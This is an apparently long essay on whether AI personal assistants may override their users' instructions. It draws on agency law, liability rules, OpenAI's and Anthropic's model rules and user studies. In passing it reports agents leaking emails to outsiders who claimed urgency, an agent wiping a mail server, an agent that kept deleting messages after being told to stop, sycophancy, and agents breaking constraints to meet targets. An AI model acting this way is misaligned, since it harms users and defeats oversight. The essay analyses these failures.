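Under the current Restatement, an agent's authority also ends when something happens from which he should reasonably conclude that his principal would no longer agree to his acting. If the direct fare jumps to $1,900 before Tom has paid, he should stop and ask. The higher fare doesn't authorise him to buy a different ticket.

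### Extension or substitute

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes an agent as an extension of the principal. Some other people with duties of loyalty, such as trustees and guardians, are substitutes for the person they serve. A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit and decides how best to use it. Suppose Ana's father left $50,000 in trust for the education of her nephew Leo. If Leo asks for a motorbike, the trustee can refuse, although the money is for him. A guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them. Victor, the widower who keeps ordering shoes, might need a guardian if his dementia gets worse.

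| | Agent | Trustee | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the power comes from | The person the agent serves | Usually whoever set up the trust | Usually a court |
| Whether the person served can give orders | Yes, at any time | Usually not | Usually not, though her wishes should count |
| Whether she can end the arrangement | Yes, by telling the agent | Usually only under the trust's terms or through a court | Usually only through a court |
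| Whose judgement settles a disagreement | Hers | The trustee's, within the terms of the trust | The guardian's, under the court's supervision |

On each of these points, a personal assistant is like an agent. Ana set it up, she gives it orders and she can disconnect it. No will or court has given it power over her money, so a provider that wanted its assistant to act as a trustee would have to explain who appointed it. In a 2013 case that DeMott discusses, the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure were not agents of the state, partly because they "answer to no one". An assistant that follows its user only when it agrees with her is hard to call an agent for much the same reason, since it doesn't really answer to her.

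An agent's authority normally ends once he learns that his principal has permanently lost the capacity to make the decision, unless a written document provides otherwise. If the same rule applied to an assistant that Victor had set up years earlier, the assistant would lose its authority just when he needed the most help. He would do better to sign a lasting power of attorney while he still has the capacity, naming a person who can instruct the assistant.

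A court may not treat a provider as an agent even if it resembles one. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, another case from 2013, customers of a travel website named the price they would pay for a hotel room in a given area. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference without telling them. An agent isn't allowed to do that, but the federal appeals court decided Priceline wasn't the customers' agent. Once they had submitted a bid, they had no control over how Priceline found the room, and the process was almost instantaneous anyway.

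Users of Muse and Dots can send new instructions while the assistant works on an errand, which can take hours, so they have much more control than Priceline's customers had. Unfortunately, by the same reasoning, a company that makes its assistant harder to interrupt also becomes less likely to owe its users an agent's duties.

A provider could also use its contract to avoid the duty to follow instructions. DeMott describes a collector who consigned coins to the auction house Sotheby's and claimed to have told it not to involve an expert the collector detested. Sotheby's consulted the expert anyway. The contract gave it "complete discretion" to consult experts, so a New York court held that it didn't have to follow the instruction or even reveal that it hadn't. Someone selling a valuable collection can pay a lawyer to read the contract, but hardly anyone does that before installing an app.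 If terms like these were enforceable against Ana, a clause giving her assistant "complete discretion" over flights would leave her with very few of the rights she has against Tom.

### Loyal software

Long before AI assistants could book flights, some legal scholars wanted technology companies to owe their users duties of loyalty. In 2015 Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a financial adviser. Lina Khan and David Pozen were sceptical of his proposal. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued for a legal duty of loyalty because privacy notices and consent forms do little to correct the imbalance of power between companies and users. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, explain that online platforms fit agency law badly, since they serve many users with conflicting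 interests and rarely carry out a task for any one of them. AI assistants do carry out tasks for individual users, so the case for a duty of loyalty is stronger for them than it was for search engines or social networks.

Cheong and colleagues nevertheless think the analogy with human agents breaks down. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas different companies may train a model, run it and build it into an app. The user has no contract with most of them and can't see the instructions they have given the model.

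They also doubt that an AI agent can perform an agent's duties:

- **Loyalty.** Its developers' rules constrain what it does for the user, and outsiders can capture it too. In one study, agents disclosed 124 emails containing things like bank details and medical records after someone other than their owner called the request urgent.
- **Disclosure.** The reasons it gives may not match how it reached a decision. It also predicts its own costs badly, and the computing used on the same coding task varied by as much as 30 times between runs.
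- **Care.** One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. A court can compare a careless surgeon with other surgeons, but AI agents have no profession to set the standard.
- **Obedience.** It may miss instructions when there are many of them or the conversation is long, and it sometimes follows harmful ones.

Some of these failures may not last. Most of the studies of missed instructions that Cheong and colleagues cite are from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers accept that the evidence could look different within a year. The conflict between developers and users is more lasting. Cheong and colleagues also warn that an assistant loyal only to its user could become an "AI henchman" that helps with crimes.

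But a human agent's duty to follow instructions covers only lawful ones. Tom wouldn't owe Ana help with sending phishing emails, but he would owe her a choice of shop that wasn't influenced by commission. A duty of loyalty could therefore forbid a provider from making its assistant favour shops that pay commission, while still allowing it to stop the assistant from sending phishing emails.

Cheong and colleagues' last objection is that the threat of being sued keeps human agents honest but can't deter software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. That is true, but the threat can still change how developers build the software, just as a fine can change how a carmaker builds brakes.

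*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the argument, comes closer to this view. It first separates cases that are easy to confuse. A customer who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent for a flight under $300 is dealing with the airline's representative, not her own. When a literary agency uses software to pitch an author's manuscripts, the author's agent is the agency, not the software. The paper concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for the service provider to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

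Holding the provider liable for a personal assistant's mistakes seems right, because the provider decides when the assistant may act without asking, can insure against mistakes and earns money from the service. Employers are similarly liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Cheong and colleagues think that doctrine fits AI badly, because courts ask whether the employee was pursuing personal motives, and software has none. But they accept its underlying idea that whoever can best manage a risk should be liable for it. They suggest the law could require a company to disprove fault when it holds the evidence about what went wrong.

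They also want providers to state plainly that their assistants are not fiduciaries. That would be more honest than advertising that implies the opposite, but it wouldn't get users their money back. It might also weaken a user's claim, since DeMott reports that some American courts give weight to contracts that deny any agency relationship.

Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher suggest stronger measures in a forthcoming article. National Law Review's *The End of Shopping*, which describes the article, lists possible safeguards including independent audits, protection against self-dealing by the agent's provider and an "off" switch. New rules might also expire or come up for periodic review, which makes sense when the products change every few months.

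### The bill for a wrong purchase

In the United States, who pays for an assistant's mistake depends partly on whether it used a bank account or a credit card. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's guide, explains that federal rules on electronic transfers treat a payment from a bank account as authorised if the customer gave an agent the credentials to make it, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. For credit cards, the test is whether whoever made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority, and an assistant that exceeded its instructions arguably did.

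A credit card customer can, however, dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If she succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. So if Ana's assistant buys the wrong lamp, the shop may bear the loss if the purchase went on her credit card, but Ana may bear it if the money came from her bank account, largely regardless of who was at fault.

Ana's claim against the provider is less certain. According to Mondaq, no payment law specifically settles such disputes, so courts apply general principles case by case. In its example, an assistant books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated conditions but leaves her only an hour to clear customs and check her bags in again. She could argue that a usable connection was an implied condition. Here the assistant filled a gap in its instructions badly, and reasonable people could disagree about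 it. If she had asked for a direct flight and could prove it, her complaint would be much simpler. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises shoppers to keep their instructions as well as their receipts.

Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a California court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company isn't automatically liable, because a user who sues still has to prove the rest of her case.

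For now, a customer may get little help from her bank. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the security company Nametag, told Kiplinger in November 2026 that banks regard a purchase by an authorised AI agent as the customer's responsibility. But a week later, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reported that a New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

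Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express had promised to cover some of these losses. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026), the protection applies to US credit cards and to AI agents registered with the company. The agent must have sent American Express a record of what the customer approved, and the purchase must differ from it. The customer must first try to return the item, and can then claim the full price and other reasonable costs.

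These terms would suit Ana well if she had approved a direct flight and a registered assistant had booked one with a stop. They may not help if she had asked for the "best" flight, because claims can fail when the instruction is subjective or impossible to verify. This limit is sensible for an insurer, but it excludes much of what people ask assistants to do. It is also unclear when the cover begins. American Express said it would offer the cover "in the future", while Kiplinger wrote in November as though customers already had it.

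### British guidance and European model rules

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) adds that they are as responsible for the agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, when it made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers.

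The British guidance is written for businesses that use agents to serve their customers. It helps Ana if an airline's chatbot sells her the wrong ticket, but much less if her own assistant buys the wrong ticket from an airline that did nothing wrong. The regulator made Meta promise "reasonable skill and care" for Muse, which is closer to what she needs. A provider would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care if its assistant read a clear instruction and booked something else.

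The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. It could therefore help a user whose assistant deletes her wedding photographs, but not one whose assistant only books the wrong flight.

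The most detailed proposals for personal assistants come from the European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers whose rules are not binding. Its members adopted model rules in April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main articles. Suppliers would have to let the consumer confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. Other articles deal with conflicts of interest. A supplier that knew of a problematic seller would have to warn the consumer.

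Article 22 is the most relevant to overrides. It limits when an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own if she could not reasonably have expected them. If Ana asked for a direct flight and her assistant booked one with a stop, she might not be bound by the purchase. But under the American rules on apparent authority, she might have to pay the airline first and then try to get the money back.

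Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried at the institute's webinar that this would be unfair to sellers. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission welcomed the project but thought some of its obligations were too rigid and could hold back innovation. Tang's concern is serious, because a small hotel can't see what a guest told her assistant, and it shouldn't lose a night's income because the assistant ignored her.

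The provider can see the instruction, so it is the better party to bear the loss. A large hotel chain could arrange this in its contract with the provider, but smaller merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power, according to Mondaq. They would need a right to claim directly from the provider. The model rules in the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* address suppliers' liability to third parties.

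## Permission given in advance

Tom the travel agent may not put Ana on a different flight without her agreement, but she could agree before he starts looking. Suppose that in January, after a large credit card bill, she tells her AI assistant, "Never let me pay more than $300, whatever I say later." In March she asks it to book the $420 direct flight, so it must go against one of her two instructions.

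### Discretion, limits and locks

If Ana had told the assistant to book whatever it thought best, choosing the $260 flight would be gap-filling, not an override, even if she disliked the result. If she sets an ordinary spending limit of $300 and leaves it in place, an assistant that passes over a $420 flight because of the limit isn't overriding her either, since it is following her instructions.

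The words "whatever I say later" are different, because they tell the assistant to disregard an instruction she hasn't given yet. When she gives it and the assistant refuses, it is knowingly acting against her current wishes. Strictly, this might still not be an override, if the assistant refuses only because her rule requires it and not because it thinks $420 is too much for a flight. But someone has to decide whether she meant the January rule for a case like this one, usually the assistant.

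Her rule also permits less than a provider might assume. It allows the assistant to decline to spend $420, but not to buy the $260 flight instead, since Ana might rather stay at home than change planes. Similarly, a user who sets a $100 budget for a coffee maker hasn't asked the assistant to buy one. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling the assistant explicitly that a budget isn't permission to buy.

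### The earlier self and the later self

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. An agreement to ignore one's later wishes is therefore called a Ulysses contract. Some people with bipolar disorder write one when they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse.

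There is a good case for enforcing what Ana said in January. She may know that she overspends late at night, and that each purchase always feels like an exception at the time. If nobody will hold her to a rule, she loses one of her few ways of dealing with this. It would also be odd to respect only her latest choice, since people exercise their autonomy largely by making plans and sticking to them.

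But Ana may have had a pay rise since January. By March she knows things she couldn't have known when she made the rule, and she will be the one spending eight hours travelling if the assistant enforces it. Changing her mind is also an exercise of autonomy. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth even if she begs for it, and who then does beg. Her earlier request was calm and considered, but she made it before she was in pain.

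The crew's job was fairly easy because Ulysses had predicted exactly what he would say, the danger was death, and they could untie him once the ship was out of earshot. Ana is under no spell in March, and she may have a good reason to break her $300 rule. Suppose her father has just died and the cheapest flight home costs $640. An assistant that held her to the rule would follow her words but do her a serious wrong. The assistant should therefore normally follow the later instruction. It has reason to keep to the earlier one only when she foresaw this kind of moment and loses little by waiting.

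She might give a much broader permission: "If you're sure I'm making a mistake, ignore me." This authorises the assistant to act on its own judgement instead of enforcing a rule she chose. If she later says, "No, I really do want the direct flight," the assistant can treat that as another mistake, and do the same with every later objection. She can only take the permission back through a method the assistant isn't allowed to second-guess, such as a switch in the settings.

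### Savers and smokers in the Philippines

Economists have tested whether people want to bind themselves and whether it helps. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 randomly chosen clients a new savings account. Clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or a savings amount they had chosen, and the account paid no extra interest. Still, 202 of them (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in a comparison group.

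Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher contract in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers in the Philippines could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. Smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months. If the offer affected only the people who signed, about 27% of signers quit because of it.

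Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) reports a less favorable result, also from the Philippines. Clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Savings rose on average, but 55% of the clients broke the plan and paid the penalty, and many of them would have done better without the plan.

So locks help some of the people who ask for them, but most people who are offered one decline, and those who accept often misjudge what they can keep to. Assistants therefore have a reason to offer a lock, and a strong reason not to assume that a user wants one because she has overspent before. The smokers' contract also let them smoke at a price. Ana could likewise still buy the $420 ticket on the airline's own website, unless the assistant controlled all her money.

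### Making a lock tolerable

People who defend Ulysses contracts usually ask for specific terms, a cooling-off period and a way to end the contract. Ana's January rule has none of these, and taken literally, it would stop her from paying her rent.

Britain's rules for online gambling show how a cooling-off period can work. A customer who lowers her deposit limit gets the lower limit straight away. If she asks to raise it, the company has to wait 24 hours and get her confirmation first. The rules delay only the riskier change, and the customer still makes the decision.

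The Philippine savings account also let clients withdraw early for emergencies such as a hospital bill. A better version of Ana's rule would combine these features: "Until 30 June, don't spend more than $300 on a plane ticket. If I ask you to spend more, wait until nine the next morning, then ask me again and do what I say. Skip the wait if someone in my family is ill or has died." This would delay an impulse purchase at midnight but still let her book a flight to a funeral immediately. The same delay on large transfers would also protect her from the caller who wants her to move her $40,000 in savings, since he needs her to act before she has time to think.

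The fare might still rise overnight while she waits. But she can foresee that risk when she makes the rule, which she couldn't do if the assistant decided for itself when to be firm.

### Lava cake and the later instruction

The newest version of OpenAI's rules for its models, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, contains a case very like Ana's. A user has told the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the assistant should ask a simple question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask, since that isn't an impulse.

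The underlying principle is that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant wouldn't ask for confirmation if the user had said "order me a lava cake even though I told you not to". He considers this a valid option but thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making it considerably harder to change their minds.

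That seems right as long as the lock meets the conditions above. OpenAI's ranking of developers above users already allows another, firmer kind of lock. A budgeting app could let Ana set a limit and instruct the model not to lift it for 24 hours. The app would enforce the delay, but Ana would have chosen it by using the app. The same mechanism could enforce a limit she never asked for, so it matters a great deal who set the limit.

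The October version also addresses the claim that a user would agree if she thought about it. The assistant may help her reflect and suggest that she could regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what she might decide "as a decision the user has already made", as Mowshowitz quotes the document.

### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

Most advance permission is far less dramatic than Ana's rule. The user tells the assistant what it may do and spend while nobody is watching. OpenAI introduced a rule about this in September 2025, and in its release notes it compares the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work.

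Under the rule, as OpenAI set it out in October 2025, the assistant and the user need a shared understanding of which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, what it may use up or affect (money, time, access to data), and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording this scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the tools allowed, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope must have a shutdown timer, after which the assistant does nothing more until the user agrees to a new one. Any agents it passes work to must keep to the same scope and stop when told to.

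Under the rule, the assistant must then stay within the scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest, and "no exceptions apply". If Ana's scope covers only direct flights, the assistant can't book the one-stop flight, however much it would save her. It can tell her about the saving and ask for a wider scope, and OpenAI expects it to do this when the improvement would be substantial.

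Clubic reports that the October 2026 version keeps the ban on leaving the scope. In the London trip example, the $4,000 budget comes with a 24-hour deadline. Two other examples in the new version show that broad permission has limits the user never spelled out:

- A user tells the assistant to get a $150 flight change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The assistant may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.
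- A user lets the assistant pay a supplier's regular bills without asking if they are under $5,000. One month the supplier's bank details change. The assistant has to stop, although the bill is under the limit, because fraudsters often begin by asking for such a change.

In the second case, the assistant refuses because the permission may not cover this payment. The user agreed to pay a supplier she knew, and the new bank account may belong to someone else.

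In 2025, users could not switch off the rule that tells the assistant to limit side effects, such as deleting files or sending emails. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the rule is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an AI model, that it makes no functional difference. For advance permission, the change is sensible provided the assistant waits for a clear instruction, because someone who wants 3,000 old emails deleted without a backup should be able to say so.

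### Anthropic's preference for judgement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* explains that the company generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, because rules don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and to care about their "deep interests and intentions" as well as their immediate requests.

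Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it the user's way. When a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. It should also give weight to their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

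Under both companies' approaches, the assistant mentions the saving and books the flight Ana asked for, but the reasoning differs. Under OpenAI's rule, no saving is large enough to justify leaving the scope, whereas an assistant that weighs wellbeing against autonomy might, in principle, find one that is. In Groll's terms, that assistant would treat Ana's will as usually outweighing other considerations rather than replacing them.

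Anthropic's account of when rules work best suggests that there should be a rule for spending. It lists cases where mistakes could do serious harm, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, and where the lack of a firm commitment would give others a reason to manipulate the model. An assistant with a credit card fits all three fairly well. If sellers knew it would break a $300 limit for a good enough bargain, they would soon start inventing discounts, such as a $450 flight "reduced from $900".

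### Signed mandates

A limit that exists only in a chat is hard for anyone else to check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are digital records of what the user authorised. The user signs them cryptographically, so any later change can be detected.

If Ana is present when the assistant buys something, she sees the basket and signs a mandate for exactly those items at that price. If she wants it to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, while she is asleep, she signs a mandate beforehand with a price limit, a time window and any other conditions. The assistant can then buy tickets that meet those conditions without her. The seller and the bank can see what she agreed to, so nobody has to rely on her memory or the assistant's version of events if there is a dispute.

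European law may offer something similar. In *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, Rida (2025) describes the digital identity wallet that the EU is introducing. The wallet could hold a statement that an assistant may spend up to €100 on the user's behalf, which a website could check before accepting an order. Rida thinks the user would generally be bound only by purchases within that authority, and could seek redress from the provider if the assistant exceeded it.

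Signed mandates make it easier to prove that an assistant broke a limit, but they can't make up for a limit that leaves out something the user cares about. If Ana signed for "a flight to Denver under $300", an eight-hour trip would comply. A signature also doesn't settle a conflict between what Ana wanted in January and what she wants in March, because she can sign a new mandate in March.

### What a strict limit wastes

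The obvious objection to a strict scope is that users miss easy gains. Suppose Ana's limit is $300 and a direct flight that normally costs $420 drops to $310 for an hour. Almost anyone in her position would want it, and an assistant that passes it up over $10 seems to put the rule ahead of her interests.

The assistant can usually ask for the extra $10, which takes Ana a few seconds. If she is asleep or on a plane, she may lose the bargain and have to pay $110 more for the direct flight. She can reduce that risk without giving up the limit, for example by letting the assistant go 5% over when a fare is at least $50 below its usual price. The assistant could then buy the $310 ticket under her own rule.

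A strict limit also lets users know in advance the most they can spend across several purchases. If Ana hands over ten errands with a limit of $300 each, she knows she will spend at most $3,000. An assistant allowed to exceed the limit whenever it thinks she would benefit could spend more than that, including her rent money, even if every purchase were a good deal.

Limits can also be too tight. OpenAI warns that if the scope is so narrow that the user must keep confirming trivial actions, she will learn to confirm everything without looking. A sensible limit for groceries might therefore be looser than the user strictly needs.

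### How well models keep to limits

None of this helps much if the assistant ignores its instructions. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the whole Model Spec, the rules it writes for its models, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests also cover things like tone and personality, so these scores don't measure how often a model breaks a spending limit.

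A particular model release can also seriously violate a written rule. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, reports that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules forbade sycophancy at the time. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI released the October 2026 version of its rules, it again admitted that current models do not yet fully reflect them.

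A benchmark by Li and colleagues, published in December 2025, comes closer to testing the conflict between a limit and a good result. It measured how often AI agents broke ethical, legal or safety constraints to reach a performance target in workplace tasks. The rates for 12 models ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine between 30% and 50%. The scenarios deliberately put the agents under pressure, and the models are now about a year old, so the figures can't be used to predict how often Ana's assistant would exceed $300. But they show that a strong model can break a rule to get a better score, and that the rate varied greatly between models.

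Users can enforce some limits, such as a spending cap, without relying on the model to obey them. If the payment system rejects anything above $300, a larger payment will fail even if the assistant has found a reason to make it. Limits such as "direct flights only" are harder to enforce this way, because the payment system would have to check whether the ticket is for a direct flight.

### Whether terms of service count

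A provider that wanted its assistant to override users could put the permission in its terms of service. One clause might let the assistant "substitute options of better value", and everyone who installed the app would have accepted it.

Very few users would know what they had agreed to. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. 98% of the students missed a clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

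Modern life depends on agreements nobody reads, as providers can point out, and people are generally content with this when the terms contain roughly what a reasonable person would expect, such as a rule against using the service for fraud. But someone who hires an assistant to carry out her instructions doesn't expect the small print to let it ignore them. Rida adds that in European law mistake or fraud can invalidate consent, and that the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that materially impair a free and informed choice. So even the legal force of such a clause is doubtful there.

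Morally, the clause fails because OpenAI requires a scope to be mutually understood, and only the provider has read this one. The permission would have to appear where the user gives it and describe what will happen, and she would have to be able to say no and still use the assistant. When Matt Robb connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, he tapped "always allow". If the button had read "give buyers my home address without asking me", he would at least have known what he was agreeing to.

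## What users want to decide, and how asking and undoing protect it

A clearly worded button would have told Robb what he was agreeing to, but such a button helps only people who want to make the decision and have the attention to spare. Someone who hands over 20 errands a week doesn't want to discuss each one. Researchers have begun to study which decisions people want to keep and how they respond when an assistant asks.

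### What people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each participant rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

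Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Across all areas, people wanted the AI to do everything 15% of the time and nothing 16% of the time. On a five-point scale, they trusted an AI agent less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a person and an AI working together (3.43).

People who expected to save money wanted the AI to do more, and those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Both effects were small. People who expected the largest savings scored about 0.3 points higher on how much they would hand over than those who expected the smallest. The difference between people with complete trust in the AI and those with none was about 1.9 points.

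These answers are about handing over work, which is different from being disobeyed. Someone who wants an assistant to do all the booking may still expect it to book the flight she named. One participant wrote that an AI should find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues say that participants often wanted this kind of "bounded autonomy". Their count only modestly supports this, because participants told the AI to carry out the task in 48% of the usable answers and explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for the user in just 8.8%. But nobody had prompted them to mention approval, and many may have taken it for granted.

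Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, came closer to the question of overriding by studying how 305 people responded to more and less proactive assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action, even though they didn't always think it reduced their autonomy. They may have had other reasons, such as expecting mistakes, or may have disliked losing the decision without thinking of it as a matter of autonomy.

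### Regret over an email

In both studies, people reacted to scenarios, but in *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a real open-source agent, on made-up documents. The agent found a payment deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a two-day schedule and checked whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

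The email scored 4.65, and the other four tasks scored between 2.40 and 2.85. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, although most thought its content was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when a user regrets that the agent acted without authorisation, even if it did the job well.

The email also got the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for every other task), so some of the regret may have been about the wording. Unlike the other tasks, it also reached another person and couldn't be unsent. The researchers accept that their design can't separate these causes, and 20 computer science students are not typical users of Muse or Dots.

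One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, and still thought it should have stopped before sending. The agent had obeyed, so this wasn't an override. But people often don't know exactly what they have asked for until they see it, and a preview lets them see it before the agent acts.

### What attitudes can settle

Studies like these help an assistant interpret instructions. If nearly everyone expects to see an email before it goes out, "write to my professor" probably doesn't give permission to send it unseen. Providers can also use these studies to learn which features would surprise people and therefore need a prominent warning.

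An override isn't justified just because most users would welcome it. Suppose 80% of users would be happy for their assistant to replace direct flights with cheaper ones. That would be a good reason to offer a feature those users could turn on, but the assistant still wouldn't have permission to replace Ana's flight, because she hasn't turned it on and may belong to the other 20%.

People who say they are comfortable with their assistants may also have forgotten times when those assistants failed. In a study of 73 experienced users, Mittal and colleagues found that people often failed to recall the different kinds of failure they had met until the researchers described examples.

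Behaviour can be misleading too. A user who approves almost everything may still care about being asked, just as a diner who has never sent back a bottle may still want to taste the wine before the waiter pours.

### When a choice is really the user's

A user can tap a confirmation screen without making a real decision. At least five things affect whether a choice carried out by a machine is really the user's: whether she knows there is a decision to make, sees the real alternatives and their drawbacks, has time to answer, can refuse without a penalty, and can undo the result.

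Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, proposes a related list of conditions for the whole arrangement between a user and an assistant. The user must have authorised the arrangement, its scope must be limited, and she must be able to follow what the assistant does and contest it. The arrangement must also leave her practical abilities intact.

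Users can't object to a step they don't know about. When OpenClaw planned the students' schedules, it also saved a harmless file in their folder, and eight of the 20 were surprised to find it.

Some approval prompts contain only the question "Allow this action?", which leaves people guessing, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Others give details that don't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a request for approval describe the action in plain language, explain the agent's reasons, show how easily the user could reverse the action, and let her change it. For a decision about saving money, the request should also show what she would give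 up.

**Having time to answer.** Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't reply. That is sensible if the user hasn't decided yet, but Ana has already asked for the direct flight. If the assistant mentions the cheaper one and she hasn't answered by the time the last direct seat is about to sell, it should buy the direct ticket, because her instruction still stands.

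**Refusing without a penalty.** *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. Finding another way is often helpful, since a person who refuses access to her bank records may be glad if the agent can finish the task without them. But suppose Ana rejects a flight with a stop in Chicago, and the assistant offers one through Dallas and then one through Atlanta. Each refusal takes more of her attention, and she may give in just to end the conversation. The assistant should have treated her first refusal as ruling out any stop, unless she objected only to Chicago.

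Robb couldn't take back his address once a buyer had it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models were irreversible. But Claude itself classified the actions, and almost half were software engineering. The share is probably higher for personal assistants, because many errands end with a payment or a message.

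People make many meaningful choices they can't undo, such as selling a house, so the last condition isn't strictly necessary. An undo button mostly protects the user when another condition has failed, for example when she tapped "yes" without noticing the price. The harder an action is to reverse, the more carefully the assistant must meet the other four conditions.

It would be unreasonable to require these conditions for every detail of a flight booking. Ana can settle many details at once, for instance by setting a spending limit, and the conditions then apply when she does so.

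### Approving without reading

Even well-designed questions fail if users have stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. It is easiest to study among programmers, whose coding agents may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. They might approve that many even if they read every prompt, because most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

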